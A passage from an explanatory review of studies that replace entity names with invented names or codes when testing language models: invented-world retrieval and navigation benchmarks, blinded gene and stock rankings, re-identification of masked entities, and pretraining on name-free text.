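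If this is right, searching again after each step of reasoning should help more with invented names than with real ones. It did for GPT-5-mini and Gemini. Searching repeatedly increased the share of needed documents that GPT-5-mini found by 7.2 points with invented names and 2.8 with real ones. For Gemini, the increases were 12.4 and 4.5 points. The gpt-oss models found fewer documents when they searched repeatedly, with both invented and real names, which suggests that they handled the procedure badly.

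Memory also seems to have made up for documents that the search missed. With real names and repeated retrieval, gpt-oss-120b found 43.5% of the needed documents and scored 38.3. With invented names and one-step retrieval, it found slightly more, 44.6%, but scored only 22.1. The comparison is rough because the retrieval methods differ, but 16 points is a large gap when the model found about the same share of the evidence in both cases.

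Unfamiliar names also cause trouble outside invented worlds. *Graph-Embedding Empowered Entity Retrieval* (2025) reports that neural search models still struggle with rare entities, and that models that compare vectors find entities no better than strong word-matching methods. Word matching needs no knowledge of a name, and a string as unusual as "Yardley Raleth Quor" (the invented counterpart of the novelist Robert Silverberg) is easy to match. But it would not find a second document that shares no names with the question. A system that already has a graph can follow its links instead, as ARoG does with coded entities.

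A system that replaces names in documents could avoid this loss by searching with the real names and replacing them only in the documents it retrieves. Gu and colleagues did not test this, and it would not help with a company's private records, where the real names are as new to the search program as invented ones.

### Navigating from page to page

In the other task, an agent starts on one page and has to reach another by clicking links or going back. It can take up to 30 steps, while the shortest route has a median of five steps and a maximum of 11. The agent sees either only the links on each page or the full text as well. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 tasks that each model completed. The two Kimi K2 models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, were tested only on this task.

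| Model | Links only: real | Links only: invented | With text: real | With text: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.8 | 19.8 | 52.3 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1 | 15.6 | 41.5 | 28.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.6 | 13.2 | 31.5 | 22.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 16.2 | 45.6 | 30.3 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 45.3 | 17.4 | 49.4 | 31.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.6 | 16.2 | 45.4 | 28.5 |

Page text raised success by 9 to 14 points in the invented world, but by only 1.5 to 5.7 in the real one. It narrowed the gap between the two worlds from 31.0 to 21.7 points for GPT-5-mini and from 20.5 to 13.5 for Gemini, but did not close it for any of the six models. Thinking at length made little difference, as the gaps for Kimi K2 Thinking were within a point of those for Kimi K2 Instruct.

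Here the agents lost useful knowledge. The prompt includes advice to travel through broad pages such as countries. An agent recognises Asia but cannot know that Nystoria, its invented counterpart, is a continent unless some page describes it as one. In the version with text, the agent also reads the target page before starting, so it knows what kind of thing to look for. Printing a type label beside each link would show how much of the loss comes from missing types rather than missing facts.

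Gu and colleagues also counted how often an agent's written reasoning mentioned an entity that had not appeared on any page it had visited. One agent, navigating to the Brussels metropolitan area, reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium before it had seen Belgium mentioned. When the agents had real names and links but no page text, GPT-5-mini mentioned such an entity in 48% of its steps and Gemini in 60%. With page text, the rates fell to 35% and 15%, and in the invented world they were zero.

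These remarks are strictly unsupported, but many were presumably true and helped the agent. The counts also exclude any knowledge that an agent used without writing it down. Gemini rarely mentioned outside entities once it had the page text, but its task completion rate was still 13.5 points higher with real names.

### Limits of the comparison

Gu and colleagues did not test bare codes or codes with type labels, so their results can't show whether invented names work better than identifiers, or whether the gain in the reading condition would remain if Caleb Ardent were called "person 12". An invented name can also carry meanings of its own. GPT-4o mini named one encyclopedia "The Midnight Library", which is the title of a real novel. Some of the shifted dates are odd too, such as 2058 for the year the city called Crescendo joined an international network.

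The check for recognisable articles removes an article from both worlds if GPT-5-mini can identify the subject from its relationships and dates. These are probably subjects that models learned a lot about in training, so the gap may be larger for them than it is in these scores. Stronger models released since 2025 might also identify the subjects of some articles that passed.

As with the forecasting scores, the gap could be close to zero because real names help on some questions and hurt on others. The questions come in matched pairs, so one could count how many a model answers correctly only with real names and how many only with invented ones. Gu and colleagues report averages, but they have released the data.

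Other researchers have begun to use the real-name SynthWorlds questions without the invented-name versions. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) describes training models on invented facts and puzzles. The trained models did better on several sets of questions about the real world, including the real-name SynthWorlds questions. The paper raises the possibility that the models had only become better at combining facts they had memorised. Running the trained models on the invented-name versions would test this directly, because memorised facts don't help there.

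## Blinded and unblinded rankings of genes and companies

SynthWorlds can measure how much real names contribute, which it calls the knowledge advantage gap, because its questions have correct answers. There is no known correct ranking of a hundred genes by their promise as drug targets. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) gives a model the same table twice, once with names and once with codes, and measures how much the two rankings differ.

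He wants to let an analyst see how much of a ranking came from the table and how much from the model's training. He does not claim that the coded ranking is better. The model may have learned something true and useful in training, such as that a gene is easy to target with a drug.

Such a table is a small knowledge graph. The row for the gene KRAS holds triples such as (KRAS, mutation frequency, 42.1%), and the column headings are the relation names. Cuccarese partially blinds the table by hiding the entity names but keeping the headings.

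### How the comparison works

1. Choose the columns to hide. Gene symbols and stock tickers become codes, while numbers, units and headings stay.
2. Build one mapping for all the tables, so that Gene_088 is the same gene everywhere.
3. Look for other clues to identity. Market value and sector together give away most of the largest companies. The analyst can rescale such a column, group its values into bands or drop it.
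4. Shuffle the rows.
5. Run the named and coded versions in separate sessions, so that neither affects the other.
6. Restore the names, count the picks that the two lists share, and compare the ranks and the reasons given.

Choosing which columns to blind takes judgement. A disease's name may cue the best-known genes for it, but the model needs the name to interpret the task. Some names also carry information that a code would hide. For example, a drug whose name ends in "-mab" is a monoclonal antibody. Cuccarese advises against hiding such names. Alternatively, an extra column giving the drug's class would keep this information, like a type label.

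### Four cancers, twenty picks each

Claude, Anthropic's model, received 100 candidate genes for each of four cancers and ranked the best 20. A table gave seven numbers for each gene, including how often tumours carry mutations in it and how strongly it is linked to other mutated genes. Both the blinded and unblinded prompts instructed Claude to use only these numbers.

| Cancer | Picks shared, out of 20 | Approved drug targets found with names | Approved drug targets found with codes |
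|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 18 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Pancreatic | 16 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Colorectal | 18 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Glioblastoma | 15 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The blinded and unblinded lists overlap by 84% on average. Two random lists of 20 from 100 genes would share about four, so Claude chose mostly the same genes whether or not it could see their names.

Equal recovery of known targets is weak evidence that codes did no harm, because there were only 11 to recover. If codes made Claude miss one target in five, it would still find all 11 about 9% of the time. The targets were probably easy to spot, too. A scoring program had picked the 100 candidates, and Cuccarese had used similar numbers to tune that program to rank the targets of approved drugs highly.

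The tuning was itself blinded. Claude rewrote the program over 13 generations, seeing only numbered features and no gene or disease names. By the sixth generation, the average approved target had risen from the 68th percentile to the 82nd. Blinding causes little difficulty in a task like this, where a score measures whether each change helped.

### The KRAS example and fame bias

In colorectal cancer, Claude ranked KRAS fifth when the table listed it as Gene_088 and first when the table showed its name. With the name visible, Claude cited "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors". This claim is true, but the table has no column about drugs to support it.

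This is better evidence of memory than the change in rank, because one run is enough to show that the claim is missing from the table. It does not prove that the drugs moved KRAS to first place, since a model's stated reasons may differ from what determined its answer. Counting such claims across all the justifications in both versions would have measured unsupported answers directly, but Cuccarese reports only examples.

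He also lists the genes whose ranks changed most clearly:

| Gene | Cancer | Rank with codes | Rank with names |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTEN | Glioblastoma | 15 | 3 |
| RNF43 | Pancreatic | 20 | 6 |
| KRAS | Colorectal | 5 | 1 |
| DPP8 | Glioblastoma | 3 | 9 |
| SCN1A | Colorectal | 2 | 11 |
| KCNH7 | Colorectal | 6 | 17 |

Cuccarese uses the term "fame bias" for this pattern, in which well-known cancer genes rise when the model sees their names and obscure genes with strong numbers fall. Six chosen examples cannot establish a general pattern, and he does not test whether fame predicts the shifts across all the genes. He also suggests that the model's memory has more influence where the numbers are ambiguous, as in glioblastoma. That is plausible, but the evidence is four pairs of lists, and the overlap is the same for colorectal cancer and leukaemia, although he rates the signal as moderate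 in the first and strong in the second.

Other studies do support a link with fame. *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models ranked genes higher when they had more entries in ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) reports that models answer questions about heavily studied genes more accurately. It adds that these genes often have names that hint at their function, while the names of little-studied genes tend to be strings of letters and digits, so fame may not explain the whole difference. Preferring famous genes is also not always a mistake, because some are famous for good reason.

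### The company screen

Cuccarese repeated the comparison with about 500 large American companies. Claude picked the 20 best value investments from figures on price, growth, profitability and dividends, all rescaled to make individual companies harder to recognise. Over five random seeds, the named and coded lists shared 12 to 14 picks, with an average of 13, so revealing the tickers changed about seven of the 20.

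He concludes that famous companies benefited here too, but his examples are weak. Elevance Health and Cigna, two health insurers that are not widely known around the world, rose in four of the five runs when their tickers were visible. If each shift were a coin toss, a given company would have a 19% chance of rising in at least four of the five runs, and several of the companies near the top would do so by luck. Coterra Energy fell in three of the five runs, and a company would have a 50% chance of falling in at least three by luck.

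*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) gives clearer evidence of fame bias in investment advice. It reports that if investors followed one model's stock recommendations, 31.57% of their money would go to Apple. Several other models also favoured Apple and Microsoft.

### How much do two identical runs differ?

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some picks would change even if the names had no effect. Cuccarese acknowledges this variation but does not measure how much two named lists, or two coded lists, differ from each other, which his comparison needs. His five company runs show only how much the overlap between named and coded lists varies. For each cancer, he ran each version only once.

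Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From language-model stock rankings to testable economic rules*, provide the missing kind of measurement for other models. They gave four OpenAI models a table of up to 50 Shanghai stocks, with codes for the companies and nine characteristics for each. The models scored the stocks, and the top fifth counted as picks. The researchers ran each prompt five times for each of 72 months. These are the average overlaps between two identical runs:

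| Model | Picks shared by identical runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.6% |

The cancer study also asked for the top fifth of a list, so the comparison is reasonably close. Its named and coded lists differed in 16% of their picks, while identical runs of these models differed in 5 to 17%. If Claude varies as much as these models do, chance could explain between a third and all of the changes.

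The company lists differed in 35% of their picks, about twice the variation of the least stable of the four models, so names probably affected that ranking. However, picking 20 companies out of 500 may be less stable than picking ten out of 50, because more companies are close to the cut-off. Some variation is also normal in this kind of task. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between repeats, with about 350 repeated queries for each of 30 stocks.

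A better version of Cuccarese's test would run each prompt several times and calculate

effect of names = average overlap within a version − average overlap between versions.

Suppose two named lists share 17 of 20 picks on average, two coded lists also share 17, and a named list shares 13 with a coded one. Replacing the names then changes seven picks, but three of those changes would be expected between any two runs, so only four are due to the names. Cuccarese already has the lists needed to calculate this for the company study, since five runs with names and five with codes give ten pairs of each kind.

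Row order needs the same care, because the gene survey found that a gene's rank depended on its position in the prompt. Cuccarese's tool produces matched prompts, so row order should not favour the blinded or the unblinded version. But a single order per cancer does not show whether the same genes would change rank between versions if the rows were reordered.

Wu, Li and colleagues also tested how much judgement a coded ranking involves. They fitted a weighted sum of the nine characteristics to each model's rankings from earlier months and applied it unchanged to later months. The formula's picks overlapped with the model's by 86 to 91%, roughly as much as the model's own picks overlapped between repeated runs. When a table contains only numbers and no names, an analyst could therefore get nearly the same list from a formula, which is cheaper and gives the same answer every time.

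### Working out what a code stands for

Random variation makes names look more influential than they are. If the model works out what a code stands for (re-identification), it draws on memory in the coded run too, so the two lists come out more alike and names look less influential than they are.

Claude may have recognised KRAS even though the table labelled it Gene_088. Cuccarese warns that a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer effectively identifies the gene, yet the coded table still gave 42.1%. He prints two accounts of Claude's reasoning about the gene. One relies only on numbers from the table, but the other mentions a "codon-12 hotspot" and mutations in the "GTPase domain", which are well-known features of KRAS and are not among the table's seven numbers. The second account also gives the frequency as 38%, so it may be a loose paraphrase. If it is accurate, Claude had recognised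 the gene and its fifth-place ranking was not blinded. Replacing 42.1% with a band such as "above 30%" would make recognition harder, but would also hide how much more often KRAS is mutated than other genes in the same band.

Documents reveal far more identifying information than tables do. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) masked the names, numbers, places and dates in transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results. GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also correctly identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the quarter and year of its call from remarks about production delays, a large order and its design centres.

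Masking can also fail for less famous companies. In *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026) masked 327 earnings calls, and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters still named the exact ticker for 66% of them. The task was to predict which companies would later have to correct their accounts. The score is the chance that the model gives a company that later made a correction a higher risk rating than a similar company that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.665 from the masked transcripts and 0.651 from just the company's name and the date. Memory of the companies could therefore explain much of the model's apparent skill at reading the calls, although the transcripts may still have added something.

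Rescaled figures without text are much harder to trace to a company. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models price data on Chinese stocks, with codes replacing company names and dates. No model's first guess at the company was right more than 3.0% of the time. The strongest model included the right company among five guesses in 10.2% of cases.

A failed guess does not prove that memory had no influence. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a different prompt might bring out knowledge that one test misses. A model could also recognise the industry or the economic conditions and use what it remembers about them, even if it cannot name the company.

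In a graph, several relations can identify an entity even if none of them would do so alone. Suppose a coded graph contains these triples:

- (e1, discovered, e2), (e1, discovered, e3)
- (e4, discovered, e2), (e4, discovered, e3)
- (e1, spouse, e4), (e7, mother, e1)
- (e1, award, e5), (e4, award, e5)
- (e1, award, e6), (e7, award, e6)

Anyone told that e2 and e3 are chemical elements may soon think of Marie Curie. She and her husband discovered polonium and radium and shared a Nobel Prize in physics, and she and her daughter both won the prize in chemistry. Once a model has recognised her, it can work out most of the other codes. Type labels help a model reason, but they also make her easier to recognise and so weaken the blinding. Replacing the relation names with codes would hide the pattern much better, but the model would lose the rules those names imply.

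Results on medical questions hint that an entity's neighbours in a graph can stand in for its name. In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025), some prompts named a drug but replaced the disease's name with "a new disease" and listed the entities linked to it in a graph of drug mechanisms. Average accuracy at deciding whether the drug had a mechanism against the disease was between 92 and 94%, whether or not the prompt named the disease. The paper suggests that the neighbours helped the model recall the version of the mechanism in its training data. They may also have given the model enough evidence to reason from, and the test does not separate these explanations.

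### Hiding some columns and keeping others

Cuccarese's tool lets the analyst hide any combination of columns, but he compares only fully named and fully coded versions. Zhu and colleagues tested four versions, with the company, the date, both or neither hidden. Their trading program received only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them, so anything it wrote about a company's business had to come from memory.

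With everything visible, the model called Kweichow Moutai a "liquor leader" and mentioned a jump in another company's share price on 18 October. With both columns hidden, the printed explanations cite only returns, volatility and similar figures. With only the company hidden, the model still wrote that a stock's "valuation is now elevated", although the data included nothing about valuation. Hiding the name removed claims about a particular company, but the model still made unsupported claims that could fit any company. The paper prints three or four explanations for each combination and does not count how many were unsupported.

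Hiding names and dates changed how the model explained its trades but hardly changed its investment returns. When the model could search the market data, its median return was −2.11% with names and dates visible and −1.83% with both hidden. When it had a fixed table of figures, the median returns were −3.61% and −3.76%, respectively.

In *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, Jeon and Lee (2026) built a trading system that receives codes in place of American companies' names, and it beat the market over seven months of 2025. To check that its predictions contained real information, they shuffled the scores among the companies, and the predictive power disappeared. This test cannot show whether the information came from the data or from the model's memory, because shuffling would destroy both. They did not run the system with names, so the effect of blinding is unknown. They acknowledge that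 their codes may not block every leak.

Masking lowered accuracy in the study of credit ratings by Wu, Yang and colleagues. When GPT-4o mini read the original call, a score one standard deviation higher meant a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade. After masking, the increase was 4.7 or 4.9 points, depending on the method. A program that only replaced names and numbers left 67% of the companies identifiable, while a language model that also reworded the text left 9%. Both methods lost almost the same amount of predictive value, so the program reduced accuracy without doing much to hide the companies' identities.

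The researchers then had the model quote the passage behind each judgement. They attribute about 41% of the loss to evidence that masking removed or replaced with a different passage, and the other 59% to cases where the model quoted the same passage but judged the risk differently. So names and figures help a model interpret evidence as well as find it. An analyst who checked only whether masking preserved the right passages would miss more than half of the loss.

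*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* reports that, of the five models tested, the most capable one's performance fell the most when codes replaced names. Telling GPT-4o mini that the prompt was anonymised made no discernible difference, even on medical questions, so the warning did not make up for the missing information.

Cuccarese's comparison hides the names and checks whether the answer changes. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tests the effect of hiding evidence. In its graph of drugs, two drugs may interact because the same enzyme breaks both down, and the paper masks drug names and shared enzymes separately. Masking the shared enzymes strongly changed the predictions of a small language model trained on the task, but hardly changed those of several systems designed to use the graph. Those systems had received the relevant fact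 but did not rely on it, which hiding the drug names alone could not have shown.

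## Language models trained on text without names

A model that recognises KRAS behind the label Gene_088 can use what it learned about KRAS in training. If its training text had contained codes instead of names, it would know much less about KRAS. Researchers tried an early version of replacing names with codes in training text in 2015, with programs that answered questions about news stories. In 2026, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues applied the idea to pretraining, when a language model learns from a large body of general text.

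### News stories without names

To test whether a program could understand an article, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 stories from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, which both print bullet-point summaries with their stories. They made each question by removing one entity from a bullet point. Some questions were too easy because a program could answer them without using the article. For example, a program trained on Daily Mail stories would complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" with "cancer".

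The researchers therefore replaced every entity with a marker. In a story about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson, his name became ent212, and the question was which producer would not press charges against ent212. They first used a program to identify expressions that referred to the same entity, so that these would share a marker. They also reshuffled the markers each time a story was loaded. Otherwise, a model might have learned over many stories that ent212 was usually a presenter, and the marker would have carried information about the entity, as a name does.

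Their best models answered 63.8% of the CNN questions and 69.0% of the Daily Mail questions correctly. But anonymising spoiled some questions. One article called the same woman both Kate Middleton and the Duchess of Cambridge, so the program gave her two markers, and the model chose the wrong one. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) checked 100 of the CNN questions by hand and judged that 25 contained errors of this kind or were too ambiguous or difficult for a person to answer with confidence. Only two of the 100 required combining several sentences.

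Hermann and colleagues did not run the same models with names visible. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017) reports such a comparison for a reading program called BiDAF, trained and tested either with names or with placeholders for the possible answers. Placeholders raised its accuracy from 42.9% to 54.5% on questions about Wikipedia, but lowered it from 47.8% to 33.7% on questions about drug interactions. Neither change isolates the effect of memory. On the drug questions, always giving the most common answer from the training data scored 58.4% with names and 10.4% with placeholders, so BiDAF had probably learned the same shortcut when trained with names. On the Wikipedia questions, a single placeholder was easier to pick out than a name of several words.

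### Pretraining on codes

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, a program finds the names in each training document and replaces them with codes that include a type label, such as PERSON74 or PRODUCT42. A name keeps its code throughout a document but gets a new one in the next. The program leaves dates and quantities unchanged. It also keeps the words for relations, so a model can still learn from ordinary sentences that a mother's sister is an aunt. Unlike Hermann and colleagues' program, this one doesn't group different names for the same entity, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" usually get different codes. When someone uses the trained model, the program replaces the names in the question and any documents in the same way, then restores the names in the answer.

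Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same design and settings on the same documents. One model in each pair (the standard model) trained on the original text, and the other (the knowledgeless model) trained on the blinded text. They used five designs, with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, and trained each model on 2.5 billion tokens. They also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter design on 10 and 20 billion tokens.

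These are small amounts of training, so each model then received further training on example questions from every benchmark. The examples contained names for the standard models and codes for the knowledgeless models. The two models in each pair therefore differ in pretraining, later training and prompts.

### Recall without documents

Trained on 10 billion tokens and given no documents to consult, the standard 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 27.3% on LAMA, a test of completing factual statements, and 24.7% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The knowledgeless model scored 2.1% and 1.1%.

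The knowledgeless models probably scored this low because they had learned very few of the facts, and not because the program blinded the questions as usual. No model could have completed a blinded question such as "PERSON74 was born in", but a model trained first on names and then on codes averaged 28.5% on the same two tests, so the names were probably visible.

### Answers from retrieved evidence

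In the main test of supplied evidence, a search program gave the 1.7-billion-parameter models five Wikipedia passages for each question. Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into Google, and TriviaQA of trivia questions. FEVER asks whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In a separate test, the models decided for themselves when to search, and the researchers reported the rate of unsupported answers. Each cell gives the standard model's result, then the knowledgeless model's:

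| Benchmark | Score with passages supplied | Questions declined (%) | Unsupported answers when choosing when to search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 / 44.9 | 11 / 19 | 21.5 / 13.2 |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 / 63.4 | 10 / 17 | 18.7 / 11.4 |
| FEVER | 79.6 / 84.2 | 13 / 20 | 14.9 / 8.6 |

Cohen and colleagues say scores improved by 20 to 25% on all three benchmarks. That is about right for Natural Questions (26%) and TriviaQA (20%), but the gain on FEVER is only 6%. The standard model already scored almost 80 on FEVER, which left less room for a large relative gain.

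It is unclear how declined questions affect these scores. When the knowledgeless model could choose whether to search, it did so for only 49% of the TriviaQA questions, yet it scored 61.7. A model with almost no recall could not have answered many of the others from memory, so the score may leave out questions that it declined. If the scores in the table do the same, one can multiply each by the share of questions answered. The share of all questions answered correctly then rises from 32 to 36% on Natural Questions and from 48 to 53% on TriviaQA, but falls from 69 to 67% on FEVER. (On FEVER, declining may sometimes be the right response, because some claims lack enough evidence.)

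The drop of about 40% in unsupported answers is the most relevant result for blinding. Some of the drop probably comes from searching more often, since the knowledgeless model searched on 56% of the Natural Questions items and the standard model on 41%. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers judged an answer unsupported.

The knowledgeless model's confidence also better predicted whether its answers were right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, a common measure of calibration, fell from 11.5 to 8.3 percentage points. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 75.6% to 79.5%. A user who discards answers below a confidence threshold could therefore remove more errors for the same loss of correct answers.

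In another test, the knowledgeless model's lead over the standard model grew when the researchers inserted irrelevant or misleading sentences. With complete evidence, the standard model scored 91.2 and the knowledgeless model 92.0. With the inserted sentences, they scored 78.5 and 82.6.

### Does the benefit come from training or from the prompt?

LARK and ARoG hide names from models that have already learned them. To find out whether training on codes does more than that, one would need to test both kinds of model with both kinds of prompt. Cohen and colleagues tested three of the four combinations. The table gives FEVER scores when the benchmark supplies the evidence, with the range across all the standard models in the first row:

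| Training | Names in the prompt | Codes in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| On names | 82.7 to 87.5 | Not tested |
| On codes | 89.6 | 93.8 |

Giving a knowledgeless model real names lowered its FEVER score by 4.2 points but barely changed its average on three tests of everyday reasoning, which went from 70.7 to 70.3. Even with names, it scored higher on FEVER than every standard model, which suggests that training accounts for part of the benefit. The comparison between rows is rough because the paper doesn't identify the model in the second row. That model scored 69.2 on CommonsenseQA, one of the reasoning tests, while no knowledgeless model in the main results scored above 48.3.

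The researchers suggest that the names may have revived weak memories. Since these models remember so little, the unfamiliar form of the input seems a more likely cause of the 4.2-point drop. A standard model given codes would face the opposite mismatch, but that result is missing. Without it, it is unclear how much of the benefit could come from simply replacing names with codes in a standard model's input.

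Other results indicate that practice with codes may matter more than forgetting facts. These are average scores for reading supplied text and for recall without documents, under different kinds of pretraining:

| Pretraining | Reading | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Names throughout | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Names first, then codes | 46.8 | 28.5 |
| Half of the detected names replaced | 44.5 | 20.9 |
| Three quarters replaced | 47.3 | 9.0 |
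| All detected names replaced | 48.1 | 2.9 |

The model whose training switched from names to codes made nearly three quarters of the full gain in reading while keeping 84% of its recall. The model trained with half the names replaced forgot more and gained less. If forgetting caused the improvement, the model that forgot more should have gained more. However, the extra training after the switch may explain some of the gain.

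Replacing names with random names of the same type should also keep a model from learning facts, but it raised the score on Natural Questions only from 35.7 to 38.1, while codes raised it to 44.9. The smaller gain fits the same explanation, although random names may also have made the training documents incoherent.

Similar evidence comes from much larger models, though it concerns category labels rather than entity names. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave Google's Flan-PaLM models examples of a classification task and replaced labels such as "positive" with arbitrary symbols. Before any training with symbols, this lowered the 540-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 82.2% to 70.7%. After a short period of training on other tasks with arbitrary symbols, without new pretraining, the model scored 80.0% with symbols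 and 84.4% with ordinary labels. Similar training on coded triples might recover some of the accuracy that an ordinary model loses under blinding.

### Missed names and revealing descriptions

The program that replaces names misses 10 to 13% of them, according to a check of 50 documents. Cohen and colleagues expect most of the missed names to be rare, and the very low recall scores suggest that the models learned little from those names.

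Missed names could do more harm when someone uses the model, because a name left in the question won't match its code in the evidence. If the program missed 13% of mentions at random, then given two mentions of the same name, it would replace one and miss the other 23% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since the program is likely to miss the same names repeatedly.

One of the paper's examples contains this error. The claim is that the actor who played Jack in *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. After blinding, the claim still contains "Jack" and "Titanic", but the evidence is only that PERSON442 portrayed PERSON286 and was born in GPE861. Nothing connects Jack with PERSON286. The knowledgeless model judged the claim true, which it is, but the evidence it was given did not support that answer.

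The program can also replace words that are not names. It changed "microwave" to PRODUCT195 in a question about whether a microwave would heat a brick faster than a glass of water. The model answered "no", although the altered question gave it no way to identify the kind of appliance.

Re-identification is possible during training too. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country. A model trained on many such descriptions could learn facts about a person whose name never appears in its training text.

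### Would it work for large models?

The benefit did not shrink with more training within the range that Cohen and colleagues tested. On Natural Questions with retrieved passages, the knowledgeless model led by 8.3 points after 2.5 billion tokens, 9.2 after 10 billion and 9.9 after 20 billion, although the first figure comes from a different design. But current large models train on trillions of tokens, and even 20 billion is only about 12 tokens per parameter for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

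Part of the gain may be specific to small models. The knowledgeless models also did about five points better on CommonsenseQA, where questions such as how to show agreement with someone contain no names to hide. Perhaps not having to memorise names freed some of a small model's limited capacity for other things, in which case a large model would gain less. When the prompt included instructions but no meaningful labels, the benefit of symbol training for Flan-PaLM also shrank with size, from 15.8 points at 8 billion parameters to 9.3 at 540 billion.

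But larger models do not necessarily use supplied text less. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. On multiple-choice questions, retrieved passages improved accuracy most in the larger models with more training. Passages that a model had seen in training still gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of new ones, measured by the probability of the correct answer. A model can evidently benefit from evidence about things it has already read, so removing the names from its training may not be necessary.

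Training can also keep facts out of a model's weights without hiding names. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) extracted a database of 54.6 million triples from Wikipedia and trained models to look facts up in it. When a training sentence gives Napoleon's birthplace, the model learns to request it from the database and is not rewarded for predicting it. A trusted source supported 31.9% of the facts in biographies written by one such model with 382 million parameters, compared with 14.0% for a matched ordinary model and 34.0% for the much larger Llama 2 7B. The names stay visible, so such a model can still match a question to the graph. Correcting a triple changes the fact the model retrieves.
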